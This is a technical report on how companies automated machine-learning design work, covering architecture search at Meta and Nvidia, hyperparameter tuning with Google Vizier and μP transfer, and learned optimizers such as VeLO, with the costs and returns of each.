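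The researchers first tried a wide search, in which the software built networks from basic operations and took almost nothing from the production design. It trained 5,000 candidates briefly, and the researchers trained the best 100 further. One finalist lowered normalized entropy, Meta's measure of prediction error, by 0.10%, which Meta considers significant. But the finalists needed about three to five times as much computation as the production model, and the search took the equivalent of 209.5 days on 64 GPUs. Meanwhile, Meta's engineers had invented a new design, DHEN, which was more accurate than the finalists but needed even more computation.

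In a narrower search, the researchers started from DHEN and let the software choose only the widths of its parts. The largest version had 93 widths to choose, with nine options for each. The resulting model used as much computation as Meta's strongest hand-tuned model, and its error was just over 0.02% lower. That is about a fifth of the gain the researchers had called significant, although the gap was still growing as training continued.

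Other products benefited more. For one of them, Rankitect found an improved model that stayed within the computation limit. An AutoML tool that Meta already had in production had used eight times as many GPU-hours and found a more accurate model, but that model exceeded the limit. Meta tested the Rankitect model on live traffic and measured a statistically significant gain. Another model found by architecture search cut computation by 31.5% to 40% in three products, with slightly lower error in two and slightly higher error in the third.

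The people who designed DHEN had already done the difficult part before these narrow searches began. The searches used weight sharing and took between 1,536 and 6,144 GPU-hours, or about $5,000 to $18,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, compared with nearly $1 million for the wide search.

A companion project used software to search for network sizes and training settings together, training 130 candidates. *AutoML for Large Capacity Modeling of Meta's Ranking Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares the results with an enlarged model that engineers had tuned to predict clicks on Instagram.

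| Instagram click model | Error compared with production | Queries per second compared with the engineers' model |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' enlarged model | −0.32% | Baseline |
| Searched model, same error | −0.32% | +24.9% |
| Searched model, lowest error | −0.36% | −8.2% |

Meta chose the most accurate version for its live test, even though that version handled fewer queries than the engineers' model. Yin and colleagues report that these results sped up the adoption of AutoML in Meta's ranking systems. They also warn that a search has to earn back its computing cost to be worth using in production.

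### Language models from 2024 to 2026

Large language models cost too much to train for any company to try thousands of candidates from scratch. Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs that run them, avoided this by starting with a trained model. In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It has 80 layers, each with an attention part, which relates a word to earlier words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. The software could keep each part, shrink it, replace it with something simpler or remove it. With six options for attention and nine for feed-forward, each layer has 54 possible versions, which gives about 10<sup>138</sup> possible models. The order of the layers and the size of their inputs and outputs stayed fixed so that the pieces would fit together in any combination.

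The method has five steps:

1. The software trains each replacement part to imitate the original part.
2. It measures the speed and memory use of each part on the GPU that will run the finished model.
3. It puts each part into the original model on its own and measures how much the output changes.
4. It picks one version of every layer so that the total change is as small as possible within the limits on speed and memory.
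5. It trains the assembled model as a whole to imitate the original.

The fourth step resembles packing a suitcase with a weight limit. In simplified form, it is

$$\min_{x}\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}x_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}x_{ij}\le M,\quad \sum_{i,j} t_{ij}x_{ij}\le L,\quad \sum_{j}x_{ij}=1$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the software picks version $j$ for layer $i$ and 0 otherwise. That version changes the output by $d_{ij}$, uses $m_{ij}$ of memory and takes time $t_{ij}$; $M$ and $L$ are the limits. Standard software solves this in seconds. The sum treats the damage from each replacement as independent of the others, which is only roughly true, and the final training repairs some of the mismatch.

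The result, Nemotron-51B, fits on a single H100 GPU, produces 2.17 times as much text per second as the original model and keeps 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy. Its training used at most 45 billion tokens (word fragments), about 0.3% of the 15 trillion that Meta used for the original.

Jet-Nemotron, which Yuxian Gu and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2025, also began with a finished model. They froze its feed-forward weights, then searched for which attention layers to keep and for replacements for the rest that need less computation. Full attention compares each new word with all the earlier ones, so replacing it saves more computation on longer texts. On very long inputs, the model with 2 billion parameters generated text up to 53.6 times as fast as a conventional model of similar size.

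*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a search aimed mainly at reducing memory use. Nvidia cut a model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion so that it could run on a computer with 24 gigabytes of memory. At about two bits per parameter, the original's weights alone would take up 30 gigabytes, and the smaller model's take up about 18.5. The original is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its feed-forward networks, called experts, for each word. The search kept the number of experts used for each word fixed.

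Liquid AI, which develops small models for phones and laptops, searched for an architecture before training instead of shrinking a finished model. Its software ran candidates on a Samsung phone and a laptop processor and rejected any that were too slow or used too much memory (Liquid AI, 2025, *LFM2 Technical Report*). It ranked the rest partly by their results on more than 50 quality tests. The number of parameters was fixed for each model size, but the layers could use attention, short convolutions or several newer designs that process long texts with less computation. The search repeatedly produced a simple mixture of attention and short convolutions. In the model with 1.2 billion parameters, six of the 16 layers use attention and the other ten use short convolutions.

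An earlier Liquid AI search used perplexity as a proxy for quality and the model's cache size as a proxy for efficiency, but its gains did not carry over reliably to real tasks and devices. The developers found that measuring the real objective mattered much more than the choice of search method. This fits the earlier finding that elaborate search strategies often did little better than random choice.

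Liquid AI reports that LFM2 is up to twice as fast as similar models, but the advantage depends on the comparison. On a Samsung Galaxy S25, the 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2 processed a prompt of about 1,000 tokens at 335 tokens per second, compared with 229 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 377 for Google's Gemma 3 1B. With prompts four times as long, Gemma also generated its answers faster than LFM2.

Nvidia had bought much of its expertise in this field by acquiring Deci, an Israeli start-up that specialised in architecture search and sold models and software to other companies. According to Globes' *Nvidia to buy Israeli deep learning co Deci AI* (2024), Deci claimed that vehicles used its models to process road images and that a large chatbot maker had replaced models by Mistral and Meta with Deci's. Calcalist's *Nvidia to Acquire Deci for $300 Million* (2024) gives an estimated price of $300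 million, compared with a valuation of about $200 million two years earlier. Nvidia told the newspaper that Deci's skill in architecture search would complement its own work.

Nvidia completed the purchase in May 2024 and dissolved Deci as a separate company. *Puzzle* appeared six months later with two of Deci's founders, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv, among its authors, so Nvidia kept using what it had bought. The price also covered staff, software and customers, so we can't infer from it what the search technology was worth alone.

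### Does heavy use explain the pattern?

Most of these uses involve models that handle enormous numbers of requests. Google and Meta could justify these searches under the break-even rule even if faster research were worth nothing to them. But in several cases, companies' own serving bills don't fully explain why they kept using architecture search.

Liquid AI's models and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt run on other people's devices, so their developers don't pay for each answer. A model that doesn't fit in a device's memory is useless to the customer, however little it costs to run. Nvidia also lets anyone download Nemotron-51B, so users get much of the saving. Nvidia probably earns its return by making its GPUs more attractive to buy.

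Meta's Instagram test is a different kind of exception, because the company accepted a slower model to get better predictions. Heavy use still mattered, since a small improvement in predicting clicks is worth more when it applies to a great many ads.

Savings on training can also be large enough to pay for automation. *CATWILD* describes software that automatically tunes how Google's compiler translates models into instructions for TPUs. This is not architecture search, but Google applied it to a large portion of its TPU training work and saved a significant number of chips. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent, later found more savings in Google's computing.

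The record suggests that companies kept using architecture search to fit designs that already worked to a cost they could measure. Meta's broad Rankitect search, which tried to replace the design itself, gave a less convincing return than adjusting the widths in DHEN. It is unknown whether the developers of the largest commercial chatbots search for architectures in this way. Their serving costs give them a strong reason to do so, but they also have a strong reason to keep the results secret.

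Two of Google's cases do involve faster research. Anil and colleagues note that dozens of engineers may be running experiments on the search-ads model at once, and a training step that takes 16% less time lets the same chips run up to 19% more experiments. In another production model, which recommends items to users, a search sped up the whole system by more than 10%. Google's engineers compared this to what a team of more than ten experts had historically achieved in about half a year. If the comparison is fair, the search saved Google several person-years of skilled work as well as computing time. Google was already paying people to improve this model, with a new version about every six weeks, so the search was worthwhile even if the company didn't place a high value on future research.

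## Automated hyperparameter tuning

A company can keep a good network structure for years, but its engineers must choose a learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters for nearly every model they train. Some of these choices are very precise. EfficientNet's training recipe, for example, multiplies the learning rate by 0.97 every 2.4 passes through the data. Yu and Zhu (2020), in *Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, consider such values too tricky to set purely by hand.

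The simplest automated method is grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting. It soon becomes impractical, since five settings with ten values each require 100,000 training runs. Random search draws combinations at random and usually finds better settings in the same number of runs. Suppose a researcher has nine runs to tune two settings, and only the learning rate turns out to matter. A three-by-three grid tests three learning rates, while nine random draws test nine. But neither method uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones.

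### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization uses the results of past trials to choose the next one:

1. The software trains the model with a few different settings and records the scores.
2. It fits a probability model to those trials. This is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar scores. For any untried setting $x$, it predicts a score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, which is larger far from the settings already tried.
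3. It searches the untried settings for the one that looks most worth a trial.
4. It trains the model with that setting, adds the result to the record and goes back to step 2.

A common way to rank the candidates in step 3 is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a setting should beat the best score so far, $f^*$, counting any shortfall as zero:

$$EI(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x)-f^*,0)\big]=(\mu(x)-f^*)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma(x)\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu(x)-f^*}{\sigma(x)}$$

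Here $f(x)$ is the unknown score, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $z$. Suppose the best plant classifier so far is 91.0% accurate. The software predicts 91.2% for setting A, give or take 0.1 points, and 90.8% for setting B, give or take a full point. A has an expected improvement of 0.20 points and B of 0.31. The software tries B because, although B's predicted score is slightly below the current best, B might turn out much better.

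*Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik et al., 2017) describes Google's internal tuning service, which by default used expected improvement for jobs of under a thousand trials. Google later changed the rule, and *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (Song, Zhang et al., 2024) ranks settings by $\mu(x)+1.8\,\sigma(x)$, which gives A a score of 91.4 and B a score of 92.6. The weight of 1.8 favours uncertain settings so strongly that the software would otherwise run many early trials at the extreme corners of the search space, so Vizier at first considers only settings fairly close to those it has tried and widens the range as it goes.

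Bayesian optimization suits problems with few settings and trials that take a lot of computation. With a simple Gaussian process, ten times as many trials need about a thousand times as much computation, so Vizier uses other methods for very long jobs. Bayesian optimization's advantage over random search also shrinks as the number of settings grows. Golovin and colleagues tested Vizier's algorithms on standard mathematical functions against a random search with twice as many trials, and found random search highly competitive only on problems with many settings, such as more than 16.

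### Stopping weak trials early

A tuner can also save computation by dropping bad settings before training finishes. *Successive halving* gives many settings a little training, then repeatedly keeps only the best fraction for longer training. Li and Talwalkar used it in one of their random searches for network cells.

Suppose full training of the plant classifier takes 27 passes through the photographs, and the software keeps the best third of the settings after each round. It trains 27 settings for one pass, then the best nine for three passes, the best three for nine, and the last one for all 27. Even if the software restarts training every round, each round takes 27 passes, so the total is 108. Training all 27 settings in full would take 729.

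The danger is that some good settings start slowly. A low learning rate often looks poor after one pass and ends up ahead. Hyperband deals with this by running successive halving several times, starting with fewer settings and more training each time:

| First round | Later rounds | Total passes |
|---|---|---|
| 27 settings for 1 pass | 9 for 3, 3 for 9, 1 for 27 | 108 |
| 12 settings for 3 passes | 4 for 9, 1 for 27 | 99 |
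| 6 settings for 9 passes | 2 for 27 | 108 |
| 4 settings for 27 passes | None | 108 |

Hyperband therefore tries 49 settings in 423 passes, about a third of the 1,323 needed to train all 49 fully. The last row is ordinary random search, which doesn't drop settings that improve slowly at first but tries only four settings. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) cover both Hyperband and Bayesian optimization in a review of automated tuning, and some tools combine the two.

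Vizier has its own stopping rules. The simpler one ends a trial if its best result so far is worse than the median of the running averages that completed trials had reached by the same point. In tests by Golovin and colleagues, random search with this rule ran two to three times as fast and still always found the best trial. A more elaborate rule, which predicts each trial's final score from its progress, reached similar results with about half as many processor-hours.

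Population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, changes the settings while the models are training. It trains a group of models in parallel, each with its own settings. From time to time, the software replaces the weights and settings of the weakest models with those of stronger ones, then slightly alters the copied settings. This produces both a trained model and a schedule for its settings, such as a learning rate that falls over time. The method needs enough processors to train the whole group at once, which is easy with small networks but very expensive with large ones.

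### What Google used Vizier for

By 2017, Vizier handled all hyperparameter tuning at Alphabet, Google's parent company. In *Open Source Vizier*, Song, Perel and colleagues (2022) call it Google's de facto tuning service and report thousands of monthly users in research and production. According to Song and colleagues, it had tuned more than 70 million objectives by 2024. Architecture search never came close to this scale of adoption.

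However, an "objective" is anything a user asks Vizier to improve, and it need not involve machine learning. Google used the service to choose fonts and thumbnail sizes for its websites, and to decide how to weigh relevance against distance in Google Maps results. Its engineers also tuned a recipe for chocolate chip cookies, with contractors baking each suggestion and staff rating the results. As the service spread, more users brought functions that needed few resources to evaluate and that they wanted to test a very large number of times. The 70 million objectives therefore can't all be AI models, and none of the Vizier papers gives the share that were.

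The papers on Vizier do not divide its total use between research and products, though they give examples of both. Vizier tuned the controller in Zoph and Le's original architecture search and later managed the training of thousands of candidate networks. In an extreme case, one research project on recurrent networks ran millions of trials. Golovin and colleagues judged that the project would have been impossible without automated optimization, and they report that Vizier sped up other research projects by taking over tedious work. Song and colleagues add that it regularly tuned the training of language models.

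Golovin and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvements to Google's products as "perhaps even more" important, because they reached over a billion people. Google Research's *Open Source Vizier* (2023) lists Search, Ads and YouTube among the products the service had tuned.

Engineers also designed Vizier to reuse results from earlier rounds of tuning, a feature meant to suit product teams. Some production models were so expensive to train that a team could afford only a few trials at a time, but the team would work on the same model year after year. In a test with 30 rounds of six trials each, Vizier ended up 37% as far from the best possible result as random search did.

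A shared service like this easily passes the break-even test, whatever value Google put on faster research. Google paid to build it only once, each new user added little to the staff cost, and small gains in Search or Ads could have covered that cost many times over.

### Why researchers kept tuning by hand

Outside Google, many researchers used much simpler methods. For their *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) questioned authors at these two leading conferences, and between a third and a half responded. Most respondents whose papers included experiments had tuned their hyperparameters. Almost half of these did it by hand, and most of the rest used grid search. They typically tuned three to five settings and trained the model fewer than 50 times.

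Song and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that only 7% of papers used something other than random or grid search. That figure must leave out manual tuning, since so many authors relied on it, but it supports their main point that researchers seldom used more advanced methods.

Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues investigated why in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022), interviewing 20 machine-learning practitioners and surveying another 71. Manual tuning was again the most common method, although Bayesian optimization came second and most participants had used at least three methods.

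Almost everyone wanted a better model, but 69% also wanted to understand their model better. Changing a setting by hand and watching the effect lets a researcher test an idea at once. One interviewee complained that tuning software usually doesn't use the relationships between settings, even though they are "often deducible". Others wanted to avoid the work of connecting a tuning library to their computing cluster. Two academics chose grid search to avoid having to explain Bayesian optimization in their papers.

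Automating hyperparameter tuning saves time now, but it may slow later research if researchers learn things from manual tuning that improve their next model. However, Hasebrook and colleagues knew of no hard evidence that manual tuning gives better results than Bayesian optimization, and several studies found the reverse. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that manual tuning is exhausting and hard to reproduce, and that a researcher who adjusts settings after every result can end up fitting them to quirks of the validation data.

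Another survey compared different kinds of organisation. For *AutoML Adoption in ML Software* (van der Blom, Serban and colleagues, 2021), 307 people reported on whether their teams automated model selection and tuning:

| Use of automated model selection and tuning | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Completely | 8% |
| Mostly | 26% |
| Partially | 35% |
| Not at all | 31% |

Van der Blom, Hoos and colleagues report in *AutoML adoption in software engineering for machine learning* that research laboratories and technology companies were ahead of other organisations. More than 70% of their teams used AutoML at least partially, but fewer than 10% had adopted it fully. Teams with more than two years of experience used it more than beginners did, even though vendors promoted it as a substitute for expertise. One possible reason is that it is difficult to judge how long to let the software run,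 as an academic interviewee found. A practitioner at a technology company said the initial investment was too high when customers expected quick delivery.

These results are compatible with the conference survey, since a team that runs an occasional grid search can describe itself as a partial user of automation and still do most of its tuning by hand. The surveys also predate the large spending on language models that followed ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what the leading developers do now.

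Google's own published advice falls between full automation and manual tuning. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a chapter of its Deep Learning Tuning Playbook, explains that no algorithm can yet search the full range of possible settings efficiently "without human guidance". It recommends four steps, which engineers repeat:

1. Pick a narrow goal for the next round of experiments.
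2. Design and run experiments that serve that goal.
3. Learn what they can teach, beyond which setting won.
4. Decide whether the evidence is strong enough to adopt the change.

Within each round, software chooses and runs the trials, and people do the rest, as in other kinds of AutoML. The guide advises engineers to spend most of their time understanding the problem and comparatively little improving the score. For example, if an engineer wants to know whether extra layers help, the software has to find a good learning rate for each number of layers, because a single fixed rate could unfairly favour one network. Engineers lose almost no understanding by automating the search for a learning rate, since the best value may change with the next alteration to the model.

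Google's playbook recommends Bayesian optimization only at the end of this process, when engineers understand the problem and just want the best score. Until then, its chapter *Quasi-random search* recommends spreading trials evenly across the search space, regardless of earlier results. Engineers can then examine the same trials by a different measure later, and can easily see whether the best settings lie at the edge of the range. In Google's experience, when many trials run at once, adaptive methods such as Bayesian optimization also rarely beat an even search that has twice the budget, because few results are available when the software chooses the next batch.

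Google had one of the world's most heavily used tuning systems but still told engineers to keep control of the research. Its stated reason was that the algorithms weren't good enough. That is a judgement about the technology, so it doesn't show how much Google would have paid for software that could do the whole job. Language-model agents now attempt more of that job, including choosing which settings to investigate.

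### Three tuning companies

Several start-ups sold tuning as a product, and larger companies bought three of the best known. Whetlab, founded by researchers in Bayesian optimization, offered tuning as an online service. Twitter bought Whetlab in June 2015, and Whetlab closed its service to outside customers the next month. Intel bought SigOpt, which also sold a tuning service, in October 2020. The server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought Determined AI in June 2021. Ameet Talwalkar, one of the inventors of Hyperband, had co-founded Determined AI. Its software combined tuning with tools for sharing GPUs and training large models.

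The buyers had different motives. Twitter gave up Whetlab's revenue, so it presumably wanted the team and the technology for its own models. It may have been trying to improve its products, which used machine learning to rank posts and advertisements, or just to hire a few experts. Intel and Hewlett Packard Enterprise sold hardware to companies that train models, and tuning software made that hardware more useful. Hewlett Packard Enterprise later offered Determined AI's software under its own brand.

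Whetlab's public service clearly shut down, but it is unknown whether Twitter, which bought the company, used its methods internally. The present state of SigOpt's and Determined AI's technology within the companies that bought them is also unknown. None of the three buyers was a leading developer of large language models. The sales show that tuning expertise had market value, but they give no sign that any of the buyers wanted it to automate AI research.

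### When a company can train the model only once

All the methods so far depend on training the model repeatedly, which is too expensive for the largest models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million. Repeating them 50 times, a modest number of trials for a small model, would have cost about $25 billion. Stopping trials early doesn't solve the problem, because the settings that look best early in training may not be best at the end.

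Developers can tune a small model instead, but the best learning rate usually changes with a model's size. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI, presented a solution called μP (short for "maximal update parametrization"). μP adjusts a network so that the best settings stay nearly the same as the network gets wider, meaning that each layer passes more values to the next.

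The adjustment follows from how layers work. Each output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. In a layer with ten times as many inputs, one step can therefore change the output about ten times as much. μP cancels this effect by reducing the learning rate of the hidden layers in proportion to the width $n$:

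$$\eta_{\text{hidden}}(n)=\eta_{\text{base}}\times\frac{n_{\text{base}}}{n}$$

Here $\eta_{\text{base}}$ is the best learning rate for a small model of width $n_{\text{base}}$. In an example from *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), the best rate for a network of width 128 was 0.0028. A network of width 512 is four times as wide, so the rule gives it a rate of 0.0007. Some other parts of the network, such as the biases, keep the original rate. The engineers also have to start the hidden weights at smaller random values and scale down the input to the final layer.

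The rule depends on the optimizer. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives one for Muon-Kimi, a newer optimizer, in which the learning rate falls only with the square root of the width:

| Width relative to the small model | Learning rate with Adam | Learning rate with Muon-Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 16 times | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 64 times | 1/64 | 1/8 |

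Tuning a small model and reusing its settings on a larger one can save a lot of compute. Microsoft's *Maximal Update Parametrization (μP)* reports tuning a 40-million-parameter model and using its settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The large model beat OpenAI's published results, and tuning took only 7% as much compute as training it. In another test, the researchers applied settings from a 13-million-parameter model to the 350-million-parameter BERT-large. They again beat the published results, and all the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

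Tuning at 7% of the training cost would add $7 million to a $100 million run. A company might well pay that even if it never planned to train another model, because a badly chosen learning rate can waste much of the run. But Microsoft's *µTransfer* also presents the technique as a way to accelerate research on enormous networks. A laboratory that doesn't have to guess at settings can start its next large experiment sooner.

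Hyperparameter transfer has limits. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) lists the learning rate, initial weight scale and optimizer momentum among the settings that transfer, but says that batch size and training length may not. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which transfer worked mainly early in training unless engineers also adjusted weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

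Depth is also a problem. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* applied settings from a 12-layer network to other networks and found that μP worked well across widths but poorly on a much deeper network. The paper was promoting a rival method, but its result agrees with μP's original theory, which covers only width. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* extends the theory to depth.

Where theory gives no answer, developers fit a rule to experiments. They train many small models, find the best settings for each size and length of training, and draw a curve through the results. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) combines such a rule with μP. Longer runs needed a lower peak learning rate, and the best rate fell roughly with the cube root of the number of training steps $T$:

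$$\eta_{\text{hidden}}(n,T)=\eta_{\text{base}}\times\frac{n_{\text{base}}}{n}\times\left(\frac{T_{\text{base}}}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

The learning rate is inversely proportional to the cube root of the length of training, so training for eight times as long halves it. The researchers could then set the rate for any width and length of training without further tuning. But they fitted the cube-root part to runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps at a single small width. A million-step run would be 50 times as long as the longest of these, so a small error in the exponent would matter much more.

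Some companies have spent heavily on such rules. StepFun, a Chinese developer, trained about 3,700 language models to fit formulas for the learning rate and batch size, which it published in 2025 as *Predictable Scale*. The work used nearly a million GPU-hours, or about $3 million at $3 an hour. That is a lot to spend on choosing settings for one model, but it makes more sense for a company that expects to train many. The spending is therefore better evidence than most of the tuning record that a developer valued future research, although publishing the formulas let StepFun's rivals benefit too.

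Larger companies have also used transfer. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it had set their learning rates and initial weights with a technique called MetaP. Meta said the chosen settings carried over to different model widths and depths, batch sizes and lengths of training, but it did not publish the details. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi used its own version of μP for the Falcon-H1 models that year. OpenAI's researchers helped test μP, but it is unknown whether the company uses it for its current models, or how Anthropic and Google set the learning rates of theirs.

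Developers got these savings without automating more of the research loop. Researchers worked out mathematically why the best learning rate changes with width, and the resulting formula, μP, removed the need for most of the search. Tuning software is still useful for finding good settings for the small model. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) tuned only the smallest model and used μP for the rest, because full-scale searches were too expensive. In 2022, Google researchers had already claimed to remove even the small-model tuning with VeLO, an optimizer that is itself a trained network.

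## Learned optimizers and update rules found by search

Adam and its variant AdamW are formulas that people wrote and engineers still have to tune. Since 2016, researchers have tried to automate the design of such formulas. Some train a small neural network to replace the formula, and others use software to search for a better one. A company could use a better optimizer on almost every model it trains, so the possible saving is large.

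### Replacing Adam's formula with a network

At each training step, the software computes a gradient $g$ for every weight $w$, which shows how the error would change if that weight moved. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Leaving out some small corrections, the update in Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study by Nvidia researchers, is

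$$m\leftarrow\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays at 0.001, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both settle at 0.001, and the weight moves by $\eta$ at each step. A steady gradient of 10 gives the same step. If the gradient changes sign at every step, $m$ stays close to zero, and with $\beta_1=0.9$ the weight moves about a twentieth as far.

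A learned optimizer replaces the fraction with the output of a trained network. A common version, which Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) describe in *Celo*, is

$$w\leftarrow w-\lambda_1\,d\,e^{\lambda_2 a},\qquad (d,a)=f_\varphi(g,m,v,w,\dots)$$

The network $f_\varphi$ has trained weights $\varphi$. It takes in the gradient and its history and returns a direction $d$ and a number $a$ that adjusts the step size. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are small. The same network handles every weight of the model being trained, so it can run on models of any size.

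To find good values for $\varphi$, researchers put an outer training loop around ordinary training:

1. The software picks a task, which consists of a model, a dataset and random starting weights.
2. The learned optimizer trains that model for $N$ steps, with $\varphi$ held fixed.
3. The software records the model's loss, either at the end or averaged over the run.
4. It adjusts $\varphi$ to lower that loss and returns to step 1.

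With the average loss as the score, the goal is

$$\min_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(w_t(\varphi)\big)\right]$$

As in architecture search, the software has to train a model to score each candidate, which makes the search expensive.

The idea of learned optimizers dates to the early 1990s. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues revived it in 2016 with *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. Their optimizer was an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. They trained it by tracing errors back through the steps of the training run it guided. That works poorly over long runs, because each step depends on all the earlier ones and small effects multiply. After 1,000 steps, an effect that grows by 5% per step is more than 10<sup>21</sup> times as large, and one that shrinks by 5% has practically vanished.

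Later researchers avoided this problem with evolution strategies. The software shifts $\varphi$ by a small random amount $\sigma\varepsilon$, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and trains a model with each version. The difference between the two losses gives an estimate of the slope:

$$\hat{\nabla}_\varphi=\frac{L(\varphi+\sigma\varepsilon)-L(\varphi-\sigma\varepsilon)}{2\sigma}\,\varepsilon$$

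Averaging many such estimates smooths out the extreme sensitivity to $\varphi$. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) reports that outer training is often extremely unstable without this smoothing. But each estimate is noisy and requires two training runs, so the method needs a lot of compute.

### VeLO

Metz and colleagues at Google built VeLO (short for "versatile learned optimizer") to train almost any network without tuning. A tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units each, computes the change to each weight. An LSTM with 512 units runs once for each block of weights, such as a layer, and produces the tiny network's weights from the training loss, the fraction of training completed and statistics about the block. A model has far fewer blocks than weights, so the LSTM runs far less often than the tiny network, which keeps the total computation low.

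The researchers generated training tasks by randomly combining model types, datasets, loss functions and layer sizes. The models included image classifiers, small Transformers and other learned optimizers. To save compute, the researchers sampled quick tasks more often than slow ones. Outer training still took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips at sites around the world, or about 4,000 TPU-months. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts this at about ten times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

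Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each of which a single chip could finish within an hour. On about half of them, Adam with a tuned learning rate needed more than four times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same training loss, and on 14% it needed more than 16 times as many. A single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a variant of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks.

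The gains did not extend to large models. VeLO fell behind above about 500 million parameters, and also when training approached or passed 200,000 steps. With VeLO, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained unstably and did worse than with untuned Adafactor, another hand-designed optimizer. VeLO also diverged in many runs with a language model of only 100 million parameters. Adding weight decay made training stable but brought back a setting to tune.

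### An independent test

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on four larger tasks from the MLCommons optimizer benchmark: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying ImageNet photographs and predicting molecular properties. The paper compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, all at their default settings.

For each task, they set a target based on the best result that any of the optimizers typically reached after three quarters of the allowed time or steps. They then measured how long each optimizer took to reach it. If $t_{a,k}$ is the time optimizer $a$ needed on task $k$, its score depends on the ratio to the fastest optimizer:

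$$r_{a,k}=\frac{t_{a,k}}{\min_{b}t_{b,k}},\qquad B_a=\frac{1}{r_{\max}-1}\int_{1}^{r_{\max}}\rho_a(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here $\rho_a(\tau)$ is the share of tasks on which the ratio is at most $\tau$, and $r_{\max}$ is a cut-off for very slow results. An optimizer that is fastest on every task scores 1, and one that never reaches a target scores 0.

| Optimizer | Training target, by time | Validation target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by steps |
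|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, told to expect 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Two versions of gradient descent with momentum | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adam was the fastest to reach every training target, which contradicts the main claim made for VeLO. But VeLO scored best on time to reach the validation targets, and it reached three of the four.

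Rezk and colleagues suspect that VeLO did well on validation partly because it was worse at training. Several of the tasks run long enough for a model to overfit, so an optimizer that reduces the training loss less can generalise better. VeLO also takes longer per step, so a time limit stops it after fewer steps. But slow steps can't fully explain the result, because the version of VeLO set for a shorter run also scored highest when the researchers measured training in steps instead of time.

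The test also undermined the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because users have to set the expected number of training steps in advance. With the full number of steps, VeLO reached the training target for molecules but missed the one for ad clicks. With 75% of that number, it reached the ad-click target but missed the one for molecules.

Four tasks are a small sample, and none involved a language model. Better validation scores are still useful, since customers use models on new data. Developers of large language models would probably benefit less, because they train their models on most of the text only once or a few times, which reduces overfitting.

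### What VeLO had to save

Suppose VeLO makes training $s$ times as fast. A job that takes time $T$ with Adam then takes $T/s$, which saves $T(1-1/s)$. To repay 4,000 TPU-months, VeLO has to take over this much training:

$$T=\frac{4{,}000}{1-1/s}$$

| Speed-up | Training with Adam that VeLO must replace | Equivalent in GPT-3 training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 5,333 TPU-months | 13 |
| 2 times | 8,000 TPU-months | 20 |
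| 1.4 times | 14,000 TPU-months | 35 |
| 1.1 times | 44,000 TPU-months | 110 |

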